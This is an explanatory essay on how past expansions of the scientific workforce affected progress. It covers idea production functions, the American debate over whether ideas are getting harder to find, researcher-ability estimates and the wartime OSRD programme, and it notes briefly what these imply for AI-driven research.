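# Historical expansions of the scientific workforce and their effect on progress

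## How to measure what added researchers contribute

The scientific workforce is the people who do research for a living in universities, companies and government laboratories. During the twentieth century, several countries multiplied their number of researchers within a few decades. Charles Jones counted fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in American research and development (R&D) in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). Japan's number rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987.

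Economists studying these expansions ask how much faster knowledge advances when a country or a technology multiplies research labour. Artificial intelligence has made this question pressing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They think it likely that AI able to stand in for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Whether that follows depends on how progress responds to added researchers. Measuring this response requires a count of researchers, a measure of progress and an equation relating the two.

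### Counting researchers

The simplest measure is headcount, the number of people who work in research. National figures differ in whom they include. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which most statistical offices follow, distinguishes researchers, technicians and supporting staff. A country that reports all three groups will look much better staffed than one that reports only researchers.

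A professor who splits the week evenly between teaching and research counts as one researcher in a headcount but as half a researcher in full-time equivalents. UNESCO defines full-time equivalents as the hours a person or group actually spends on R&D divided by the hours in a conventional working year (Our World in Data, *Researchers in R&D per million people*, 2025). The difference between the two measures matters most where universities employ many of the scientists.

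Headcount and full-time equivalents both leave out the equipment and materials researchers use. Growth economists therefore often count effective researchers, the number of researchers the whole budget could have hired, which they calculate by dividing total research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Clancy's OECD essay *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on R&D in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of the money goes on equipment and materials, it has 500 actual scientists in both years.

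Measuring research input by spending suits comparisons between human and machine research, since a dollar spent on computers counts the same as a dollar of salary. But when a lot of new money enters a field, research inputs become more expensive, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that doubling spending may then buy less than twice as much research. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but it still treats the last person hired as if they were as good as the average researcher.

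### Measuring progress

Research output is harder to measure than the number of researchers. The number of scientific papers grew rapidly over the last century, but Clancy reports that papers per author stayed remarkably stable through the twentieth century and have risen slightly since. Counting papers is therefore close to counting researchers again, and it gives a paper on a routine measurement the same weight as the one on the structure of DNA.

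Citations roughly measure the importance of research, because scientists tend to cite what they use. Since the 1960s, a shrinking share of citations has gone to work from the previous five or ten years, and in larger fields the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly. This may be because newer work is less useful, or because crowded fields are worse at noticing good new papers. In the second case, citations would understate what the added researchers found.

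Notable discoveries come closer to what most people mean by scientific progress. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to discoveries from the preceding twenty years, and the share is now closer to half. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to pick the more important of two randomly chosen prize-winning discoveries, they showed no clear preference for those from recent decades. But recognition takes time, so any list of notable discoveries underrepresents recent work, and prizes single out individuals, though large teams now do much of the work. The Nobel committees also give about the same number of prizes every year, however much good science there is to choose from.

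Economists mostly use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country produces more with the same workers and machines, they credit the difference to technology in a broad sense. TFP covers new industries as well as improvements to old ones, but it hardly reflects discoveries without a market, such as those in cosmology. It also changes for reasons unrelated to research. Clancy cites work that traces part of the American slowdown since 2000 to rising spending on services and to workers moving less between regions. Estimates of TFP depend on the national accounts behind them, too. For China after 1978, Erdil and colleagues compare one estimate of TFP growth, 3.6 percent a year, with another of roughly zero.

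A country's TFP is a poor guide to what its own scientists added, because ideas cross borders. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, remarks that nobody believes Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of ideas invented there.

Research productivity is progress per unit of research input, for example TFP growth per effective researcher. Any flaws in the measures of progress and input also affect this ratio.

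### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of progress from the amount of research and the knowledge already gained. The usual form is:

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, usually measured by TFP, and its growth rate is its proportional increase per year. S is research input, ideally measured in effective researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets the scale and accounts for anything that makes research generally more or less efficient.

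The parallel-effort exponent, λ (lambda), measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the current rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5.

The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could sustain the same percentage growth indefinitely. If β were 1, they would add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β were above 1, the absolute amount they add would also shrink each year.

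American corn yields roughly fit the case of β = 1. Clancy reports that from 1980 to 2008, agricultural research stayed about constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, so their growth rate fell from 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent. Much of the disagreement over whether ideas are "getting harder to find" is about whether this pattern counts. Growth economists think it does, because steady growth in income per person requires steady percentage growth in technology.

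Some papers write the equation for the absolute increase in A, with an exponent φ (phi) on existing knowledge, so that β = 1 − φ. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes two opposing influences on φ. Earlier discoveries help later researchers, but they also use up the easy finds, which makes new discoveries harder. The exponent captures only the net effect.

Jones traces the idea that more people means more ideas back to William Petty in 1682, and the economists Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus built it into formal models in the 1960s. The models that Paul Romer and others published around 1990 in effect set λ = 1 and β = 0, which implies that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones's 1995 paper tested this implication. American research staff had grown more than fivefold since 1950, but TFP growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or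 Germany and a downward trend in France and Japan. Jones argued that combining the four countries, to allow for ideas spreading between them, would not make the models fit the data because research staff had grown steeply in all four. The remedy was to let β be greater than zero.

Economists still build on this form. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds a loop in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Existing knowledge therefore affects new knowledge indirectly as well as directly.

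The long-run growth rate takes two steps to derive. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate. Technology can grow at a constant rate too only if S^λ × A^(−β) stays constant. The part with S grows at λ times the growth rate of S, the part with A shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, and the two cancel when:

long-run growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) ÷ β

Growth converges to this rate from above or below. If technology grows faster than this, research difficulty rises faster than the added researchers can offset, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the added researchers more than offset the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a research workforce that grows 3 percent a year supports technological growth of 1 percent a year. This result depends on the growth rate of S, not its size. Since the number of researchers cannot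 grow faster than the population forever, population growth determines the rate of technological growth in the very long run.

### What one doubling of researchers does

Suppose technology has been growing at 1 percent a year while the research workforce has grown steadily. The number of researchers then doubles overnight and afterwards grows at its old pace. Take β = 3 for illustration, a value that Jones (2021) finds roughly consistent with American data if λ = 1.

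On the day the number of researchers S doubles, S^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ while technology A is unchanged, so the growth rate jumps by the same factor, which is 2 if λ is 1, 1.68 if λ is 0.75, and 1.41 if λ is 0.5. Technology then rises above its old path, difficulty increases faster than before, and growth gradually slows. Growth returns to 1 percent once the extra difficulty offsets the extra researchers, which happens when technology is 2^(λ/β) times its old path.

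| λ | Growth just after the doubling | Growth 23 years later | Lead over the old path after 23 years | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 1.33% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 1.68% | 1.25% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.41% | 1.17% | 6% | 12% |

The 23 years are the time that half of the adjustment takes at these values. (Strictly, half of the adjustment in A^β. The time is 0.69 divided by β times the old growth rate, so a smaller β means a longer boost.)

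A lead of 26 percent is large, equal to 23 years of growth at the old rate. But the growth rate a century after the doubling would be almost the same as the rate before it, so comparing the two could lead someone to conclude that the extra researchers had achieved nothing. Jones calls this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. To hold growth at 2 percent, with λ = 1, the country would have to expand its research workforce by 6 percent a year indefinitely, doubling it about every twelve years.

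A series of such expansions can also look like steady growth. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) argues that the American economy is far from its long-run path because education and research intensity have kept rising. Jones (2021) estimates that population growth, the only source of growth that lasts in the model, accounts for about 20 percent of American growth since 1950.

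### Why long records pin down only a ratio

The table shows how much depends on λ, but long historical series are a poor way to estimate it. When researchers and technology both grow at steady rates, the long-run formula gives only the ratio λ ÷ β. From 1948 to 2014, American TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year and effective researchers by 5.15 percent, which makes the ratio about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits that ratio, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. With either pair, doubling researchers eventually leaves technology about 21 percent higher, but growth in the first years would double with a λ of 1 and rise by 41 percent with a λ of 0.5.

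Telling such pairs apart requires periods in which researchers and technology moved differently, and the American record has hardly any. Erdil and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.974 between the two series, so 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as 3 independent ones would. Their best fit puts λ at 1.3 and β at 5.4, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The ratio λ/β is about 0.25 and is much more precisely estimated, provided that λ is above zero.

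That proviso matters because Erdil and colleagues could not statistically reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on TFP. They conclude that anyone who thinks research drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing so, not that research is useless. Sudden expansions could provide such reasons, because research labour jumps while the level of technology has barely changed.

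Estimates of β vary, and some are far below 3. Jones's 2021 paper estimates a β of about 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips. At that value, and with λ = 1, doubling research effort would eventually multiply density by 32. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled many published estimates and found an average effect of past knowledge on new knowledge just below one, which corresponds to a β just above zero. The estimates may differ partly because many studies measure knowledge by patents and others by TFP.

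### Possible causes of weak returns

Adding many more researchers may bring little more progress for several reasons. Researchers working in parallel may repeat one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The remaining problems may be harder because earlier researchers solved the easy ones. An expanding field may also recruit less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, regard this drag as temporary because it fades once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce. More people may have to wait for the same scarce equipment. Finally, poor institutions may reward the wrong work or keep results from people who could use them.

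The implications for AI depend heavily on which of these causes reduced the contribution of added researchers. A laboratory that can run thousands of copies of its best model need not rely on less able recruits, though copies that think alike may duplicate one another's work. Harder problems would slow AI as well as people. Scarce equipment could limit AI more than it ever limited human scientists, because reasoning would become plentiful long before telescopes or clinical trials did. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

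## The United States since 1930: many more researchers, no faster growth

The United States has one of the longest records of a growing research workforce, and most of the debate about that record goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared research input with progress in the whole economy and in individual products, industries and firms. Nearly everywhere, research input had risen steeply and research productivity had fallen.

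"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) compares growth in total factor productivity (TFP) across the US economy with the number of effective researchers. It calculates that number by dividing investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that covers R&D, software and artistic works, by the average earnings of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The number of effective researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been flat or falling. The paper estimates that research productivity, meaning TFP growth per effective researcher, has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research input every 13 or 14 years to keep growth constant.

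Totals like these do not prove that ideas have become harder to find. A larger economy makes more kinds of products, and researchers might spread out across them. Each product could then have as many researchers as before and improve just as quickly, while the totals would still show more researchers and no faster growth. Several growth models of the late 1990s worked this way. Testing them requires counting the researchers who work on a single product, so most of the paper consists of case studies.

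### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers behind this growth by adding up the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers and dividing it by the graduate wage. The number of transistors kept doubling at the same pace, so research productivity fell as fast as research input rose. A doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

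The 18-fold figure depends on whose spending counts as chip research. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues put the rise at 75-fold. Over four decades, an 18-fold rise means that research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, and a 75-fold rise means that it fell by about 10 percent a year. Both rates probably overstate the fall somewhat, because chip researchers also work on power consumption, reliability and cost, which transistor density does not directly measure.

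The chip figures are much better than those for the whole economy by the measure that matters for long-run growth, the difficulty exponent β, even though they look worse. Chip density doubled about twenty times while research input rose 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 15 percent more research than the one before, which corresponds to a β of 0.2. With the β of about 3 that fits American TFP, each doubling of technology means that further progress requires eight times as much research. The rapid fall in chip researchers' productivity was mainly due to the speed at which their technology advanced.

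For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared growth in yields per acre with spending on better seeds. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, to make up for falling research productivity. In Clancy's example, corn yields rose steadily while research stayed constant, but his figure covers all agricultural research, while the 24-fold rise covers only work on the seeds of particular crops. Research productivity in corn fell slightly by the broader measure and steeply by the narrower one. Some breeding also only maintains yields, because pests and diseases adapt to existing varieties.

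Medicine has no single measure of progress like density or yield, so Bloom and colleagues used several. They compared the number of newly approved drugs with the industry's research spending. For cancer and heart disease, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and compared them with the number of publications on the disease, or the number reporting clinical trials. Research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s, then fell. For health in general, Chicago Booth reports that life expectancy has risen by about two years per decade since 1950, while research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year and the effective number of researchers grew almost 16-fold. It is difficult to say how much of this reflects harder problems. Less smoking has also lengthened lives, and a new drug costs more partly because regulators ask for larger trials.

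Bloom and colleagues measured progress at about 15,000 companies by growth in sales, stock market value, workforce or revenue per worker, and compared it with each company's own R&D. The number of researchers rose by 2 to 5 percent a year and research productivity fell by 9 percent a year, so a typical firm would need 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier to grow at the same rate. This is the steepest of the declines, but it is also the least closely connected to ideas, because two rivals that both double their research may cancel out each other's gains in sales.

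### Spending and people

The measure of effective researchers includes spending on equipment, so the United States does not necessarily employ 23 times as many scientists as in the 1930s. The spending category behind it also includes films and novels, which few people would call research. If such spending grew faster than spending on scientists' pay, the number of scientists grew less than 23-fold.

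Direct counts of people still show a large expansion. Ekerdt and Wu used a government survey that asks American graduates what they mainly do at work. They calculated the share of scientists, engineers and workers in related jobs who answered "research" or "development", and applied each occupation's share to census data going back to 1960. The number of researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare this headcount with Bloom and colleagues' measure of effective researchers and find similar growth since 1960.

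The objection therefore makes little difference for the period after 1960, though it matters more for earlier decades, which this headcount does not cover. The pattern also extends beyond the United States. In 18 rich countries, the number of full-time equivalent researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while average TFP growth stayed at around 1 percent a year until 2000 and then dropped.

### Harder to find or harder to use

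Some critics accept these numbers but reject the conclusion. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and looked separately at the step from research to patents and the step from patents to growth. Patents per unit of R&D had increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised their labour productivity faster, and this relationship had stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after controlling for patents had declined. A 2025 version of the paper also found little evidence of a decline in high-quality patenting.

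If they are right, research works about as well as it ever did, and growth has slowed for other reasons. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that one reason may be that ideas have become harder to sell. A good invention adds little to national productivity if the firm that owns it cannot expand or if its competitors see no need to copy it.

There are two good replies. First, a patent can cover a large or a small invention, so firms can take out more patents by splitting inventions up or protecting smaller ones. Rising patents per researcher may therefore reflect a change in what firms choose to patent. Second, the chip and crop cases don't rely on sales data. Transistor density and bushels per acre measure technical progress directly, and research productivity fell in both cases. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* adds evidence from basic science, where Nobel Prizes now go less often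 to recent discoveries, though this may only mean that recognition has slowed.

The critics can answer that chips and corn are old technologies. Returns nearly always diminish within an established line of research, and economies have kept growing because researchers moved on to new lines. Data on whole firms and whole economies reflect such moves, since a firm can drop one product and develop another, but in those data slow sales are hard to tell apart from scarce ideas. Every measure is open to at least one of these objections, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

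The sources also disagree about why the return on research is falling. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* attributes the fall to ideas becoming harder to find, while *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, a blog post, accepts the fall but disputes that explanation. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post, takes a position between the two. It argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance. Since growth accelerated over most of history, the post treats the recent slowdown as an aberration. That is a reasonable reading of the long run, but research budgets and workforces also rose over most of that time, and budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever, nor can workforces outgrow the population.

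### Badly allocated research

Research may also yield less because the money goes to the wrong firms. In an efficient system, the last dollar of research would earn about the same return in every firm. If one firm's return stays far above another's, moving some research to the first firm from the second would produce more growth at no extra cost.

Lehr (2025) built this reasoning into a growth model in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. Lehr estimated the return on R&D at companies listed on American stock exchanges and found large, persistent gaps. The model attributes these gaps to frictions that create a difference between what research costs a firm and what it brings in. Lehr estimates that these frictions lowered productivity growth by 18 percent between 1975 and 2014, and that their worsening accounts for a quarter of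 the slowdown in growth.

A quarter of the slowdown is a lot for one cause but small next to the fall in research productivity. Without these frictions, growth would have been about 1.2 times as high, whereas the number of effective researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without raising growth. The estimate also depends on treating differences in measured returns as signs of misallocation, but some firms may earn more on their research because they took greater risks or because a project from many years ago happened to succeed.

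Academic science may waste more. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates how productive researchers believe themselves to be, and calculates that total scientific output per hour or per dollar could more than double if time and money went to those who could use them best. These beliefs are unreliable, though, because scientists have to forecast the results of work that nobody has done yet. Bad allocation can also explain a decline only to the extent that it has become worse. If American science had wasted half of its money in 1960 and still wasted half today, reform would be very valuable, but the waste would explain none of the fall in research productivity since then.

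### Who becomes a researcher

Ekerdt and Wu look at researchers' ability. If an expanding profession takes on less able recruits, output per researcher falls even when ideas are as easy to find as before.

Dividing research spending by wages does not correct for this, because the result is close to a headcount. If new recruits are half as productive as established researchers and earn half as much, a given budget would pay for twice as many of them. Dividing that budget by their average pay would then give twice as many effective researchers, although their total research ability is the same.

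To estimate how far average ability fell, Ekerdt and Wu used a Roy model, in which people choose the occupation that suits them best. Everyone has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, and people go to college if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Graduates also have one specific ability for research and another for other graduate work. They choose research if its pay and other attractions outweigh those of other graduate work.

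The share of workers who do research can grow because more people go to college or because more graduates choose research. In the United States, the growth came entirely from more people going to college. College graduates rose from 10.5 percent of the workforce in 1960 to 37 percent in 2017, while the share of graduates who work as researchers fell from 5.6 to 3.7 percent.

Ability is not observable, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They relied on two patterns:

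- **Pay became more unequal** among researchers and among other graduates. This is what one would expect if colleges admitted people of lower ability than before. The larger the gap between the new graduates and the old, the more the spread of pay should increase. Ekerdt and Wu chose the spread of general ability that makes the model reproduce the actual increase.
- **People who changed jobs** were probably close to indifferent between research and other work. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, those who left research had earned about 8 percent less than the researchers who stayed. Those who left other graduate work for research had earned about 20 percent more than the colleagues they left behind. Borderline researchers thus seem to be weaker than the average researcher and stronger than the average graduate in other work.

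The November 2024 draft estimates that average researcher ability fell by 48.9 percent between 1960 and 2017. Nearly all of the decline comes from the growth of college education. The falling share of graduates who go into research slightly raised the average. Total research ability still increased about threefold, because the number of researchers grew sixfold while their average ability roughly halved.

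The fall in average researcher ability affects the forecast of long-run growth through the idea production function. A fall of 48.9 percent over 57 years is a compound decline of about 1.2 percent a year. (The draft gives 0.86 percent, which is 48.9 divided by 57, but its later results match the compound rate.) Ekerdt and Wu use annual growth rates of 2.6 percent for the number of researchers and 1.5 percent for TFP. Without a correction for ability, research grows 1.72 times as fast as technology, so β is 1.72. With the correction, research grows by only 1.4 percent a year, and β drops to 0.93.

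Long-run growth is inversely proportional to β, so using 0.93 instead of 1.72 for β multiplies the growth forecast by 1.85. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by 1.08 percent a year instead of 0.58 percent. The ratio of incomes per person in two economies growing at these rates would double every 138 years.

The factor of 1.85 is less reliable than the estimate of ability. A sixfold increase in researchers over 57 years corresponds to 3.1 percent a year, not 2.6, and at that rate the same calculation raises the forecast by a factor of only 1.6. The factor has also changed between versions. In May 2024, Ekerdt and Wu more than doubled their forecast of long-run growth. The abstract on Wu's website, for a version with data up to 2021, gives no factor, only "substantial upward revisions".

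The ability estimate has held up better. The July 2026 appendix gives a fall of 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021, up from 48.9 percent. The annual decline is still about 1.2 percent, and the four extra years explain somewhat more than half of the increase. When Ekerdt and Wu repeated the estimation on 1,000 resampled datasets, the results mostly stayed within a few percentage points.

This selection effect depends only on researchers' share of the workforce, whereas the crowding described by the parallel-effort exponent λ continues for as long as the number of researchers grows. Part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured would then be a one-off effect of expansion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accordingly expect weaker diminishing returns from AI researchers.

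### Do earnings reveal research ability?

The estimated fall in ability depends heavily on Ekerdt and Wu's assumption that selection by ability caused the entire increase in pay inequality among researchers and other graduates. But American pay has become more unequal for many reasons, including new technology and very high salaries in a few industries and firms. According to the paper's appendix, if a tenth of the increase in inequality had some other cause, the estimated fall would shrink by about 15 percent, from 52.6 percent to roughly 45 percent.

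The model also assumes that general ability affects who goes to college but not which graduates become researchers, and this assumption may matter even more. In the model, researchers therefore have the same average general ability as graduates overall, and that average fell as colleges admitted more of the population. But real research careers usually require further degrees and competitive selection. If laboratories still hire mostly from the top of a much larger pool of graduates, the average ability of researchers fell by less than the model implies.

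Pay is also an imperfect measure of what a scientist contributes to knowledge. A theorem may be very valuable to others without raising the mathematician's salary, and universities often pay by rank and seniority. Finally, the model holds the distribution of ability in the population fixed. Better schooling, health and research training could have made later generations more capable, but the 49 percent would not reflect this because it estimates how much worse the mix of people became, other things equal.

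Ekerdt and Wu checked several alternative explanations. Adjusting earnings for gender and race barely changes the results, and trends are much the same among researchers under 35, so an ageing workforce is not the cause. Immigration makes more of a difference. In the baseline model, ability falls by 37.6 percent from 1970 to 2021, compared with 31.7 percent if immigrants can differ from other Americans in average ability. But that version places the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of research ability among the American-born, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible.

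Test scores point in the same direction as the evidence from pay. The appendix compares scores on a military aptitude test from two long-running surveys of young Americans, which began in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later survey than in the earlier one. Workers in other occupations showed no such change.

Patent data show a similar pattern. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. They also produced fewer breakthrough patents. This comparison cannot separate inventors' ability from other causes, since later patents would also look weaker if inventors had to learn more before they could contribute, or if the best ideas had already been used. It also fits poorly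 with Fort and colleagues' finding that high-quality patenting has held up.

The most direct evidence comes from Denmark, where doctoral enrolment expanded after the government changed its policy in 2002. Ekerdt and Wu cite *Tapping into Talent*, a 2020 paper by the economists Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato, who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially as enrolment grew. The IQ tests measured ability before the students had earned researchers' salaries, and the cause of the expansion is known. But IQ is only one part of what makes a good scientist, and a lower average does not mean that the additional students contributed little. The Danish case supports the claim that average ability falls as the workforce expands, but it cannot confirm that the average ability of American researchers fell by half, especially since the American expansion came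 through undergraduate education and took sixty years.

### What the American series can identify

The American data are clear evidence against constant research productivity, as they were in Jones's 1995 test. The case studies also make it hard to defend that theory by arguing that researchers are spread over more products, because research productivity has declined within single products too.

The data are much less informative about the causes, because harder problems, less able recruits, badly allocated money and slow adoption of new ideas would all produce growth that stays flat as the number of researchers rises. The estimates above allow a rough breakdown. The number of researchers has risen sixfold since 1960. Lower average ability could offset a factor of two, and Lehr's frictions a factor of 1.2 at most. Harder ideas, duplicated work, scarce equipment and slow adoption would then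 have to account for the remaining increase of roughly 2.5-fold. This remainder is only approximate because the estimates come from different samples and periods, and national totals can't be used to divide it further.

The data also don't show how the country would have fared with fewer researchers. If λ is 1 and research input had stayed at its 1960 level, TFP growth would have fallen from 1.5 percent a year to about 0.6 percent by 2017 with a β of 1.72, or 0.8 percent with a β of 0.93. American technology would then have been 20 to 28 percent less advanced than it was. On these assumptions, the added researchers achieved a great deal, because their work kept growth constant. But that conclusion depends on the assumed λ, and Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero.

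## Wartime research and the Moon programme: two surges with a fixed goal

Sudden expansions of research can be more informative than steadily rising national totals. Twice in the twentieth century, the US federal government rapidly concentrated scientists and money on a goal with a deadline. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised civilian research for the Second World War from 1941 to 1947, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) landed people on the Moon in 1969. Economists have compared the places and industries that did this work with those that did not. They found lasting growth in invention after the war, but no measurable gain in productivity from the space race.

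### How the wartime office worked

Before the war, the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists for military research. A year later Roosevelt turned it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the office operated. The OSRD spent $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, which was ten to a hundred times what the whole government had previously invested in research.

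Bush's main condition for a project was that it help win the current war. He therefore put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. Most weapons projects began in small specialist sections, where scientists discussed a problem with officers who knew it from the field. The section then drafted a plan that listed likely contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the plan at its weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and more than thirty committees of medical researchers graded them. Most of the money went to applied work. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

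Universities and companies carried out the research. The OSRD surveyed their staff and facilities and preferred contractors that needed the fewest new people, machines and buildings. As a result, ten universities received 61.5 percent of the money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23 percent.

Contracts stated the objective in general terms, left the method to the researchers and required a final report by a set date. They typically ran for about six months, and the office extended them if the work was going well. Contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing. Several companies refused the original patent terms, which let the government decide who would own their inventions. The office then offered companies the first right to patent, in return for a free licence for military use. It generally kept the patents where it had paid for a new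 laboratory.

The number of teams depended on the kind of problem. Radar research centred on MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. The research built on the cavity magnetron, a microwave generator that a British delegation had brought over in 1940. The office rejected a suggestion to divide the work among several universities, because the parts of a radar system depend too closely on one another to be developed separately.

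Nobody knew how to make enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so the office paid for several methods at once. Five remained by May 1942, and the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all of them before any had been shown to work. In December a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, but its reactor would have needed 70,000 years to produce enough plutonium for one bomb. Three methods were left when the Army took over the work in 1943.

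This kind of duplication is deliberate. It speeds up the work but uses far more resources. Suppose each of five methods has an independent 30 percent chance of working. Trying all five raises the chance that at least one works to 83 percent, so five times the effort gives less than three times the chance of success. A parallel-effort exponent λ below 1 describes the same kind of diminishing return.

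The malaria programme had an even lower success rate. It supported the testing of over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans, but soldiers ended up taking atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. The search did produce chloroquine, which arrived too late for the war but became a major treatment afterwards.

Parallel work may even have delayed penicillin. Some chemists tried to synthesise the drug while companies learned to grow it from mould. The companies reportedly hesitated to build large plants because a synthetic version might make the plants worthless. The synthesis failed during the war, but monthly output of natural penicillin rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough for about 650,000 patients. Production had been the bottleneck, and more chemists would have done little to relieve it.

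The OSRD therefore kept working on its inventions after they left the laboratory. One of its offices found manufacturers for test batches. Radar companies sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device before planning how to make it, and the researchers stayed with the project through manufacturing. Other scientists went to the front to train crews and find out why equipment failed there.

Much of this history comes from people who ran the OSRD, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had policies to promote. The record also cannot show how quickly the same scientists would have succeeded under a different system. The urgency of the war made companies, universities and officials unusually willing to cooperate, so it is difficult to credit the success to the office's methods alone.

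### Local invention after the war

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used patents to study the OSRD's lasting effects. They identified 3,137 inventions that the OSRD had funded and linked them to all American patents from 1920 to 1979. Their earlier working paper, *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), describes the method most fully. At the height of the war, federal money supported the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

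They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They measured each cluster's exposure to the OSRD as the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that the office had funded. They then compared how much patenting changed from its prewar level in more and less exposed clusters. This comparison removes the effect of permanent advantages, such as a good university nearby, but it is valid only if patenting in the exposed clusters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as in the rest, as it had in the 1930s.

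Clusters with twice the OSRD share of patents produced 20 percent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970, the clusters with the highest shares were producing 40 to 50 percent more than clusters without OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, the home of MIT and Harvard, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell almost to their prewar level when it ended, but by 1965 they were at more than ten times that level. The gap between clusters with higher and lower OSRD shares was still widening in 1970, when the working paper's comparison ends, and the published article reports effects until at least the 1970s.

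The drop after the war suggests that the later growth was not just a continuation of wartime projects. Gross and Sampat tested this in several ways:

- **Follow-on inventions** explain little of the growth, since nearly all of it came from patents that did not cite any OSRD patent.
- **Wartime contractors** were not the main source either. Most of the growth came from patent owners that had never produced an OSRD patent.
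- **Later government money** did flow to many of the same places, mostly for defence. But the effect was as large in clusters that received little of it as in those that received a lot.

They favour agglomeration as the explanation, meaning that firms tend to do better near others that use the same skills, suppliers and knowledge. Established firms in the exposed clusters patented more, other firms moved in from elsewhere or from neighbouring fields, and new ones started up. Patents increasingly cited others from the same cluster, and the largest patent holder's share declined. Employment seems to have grown as well. In 1980, counties that had done OSRD research in an electrical industry had about 90 percent more jobs in that industry than counties that had not. The job data do not go back to before the war, so some of this gap may predate it.

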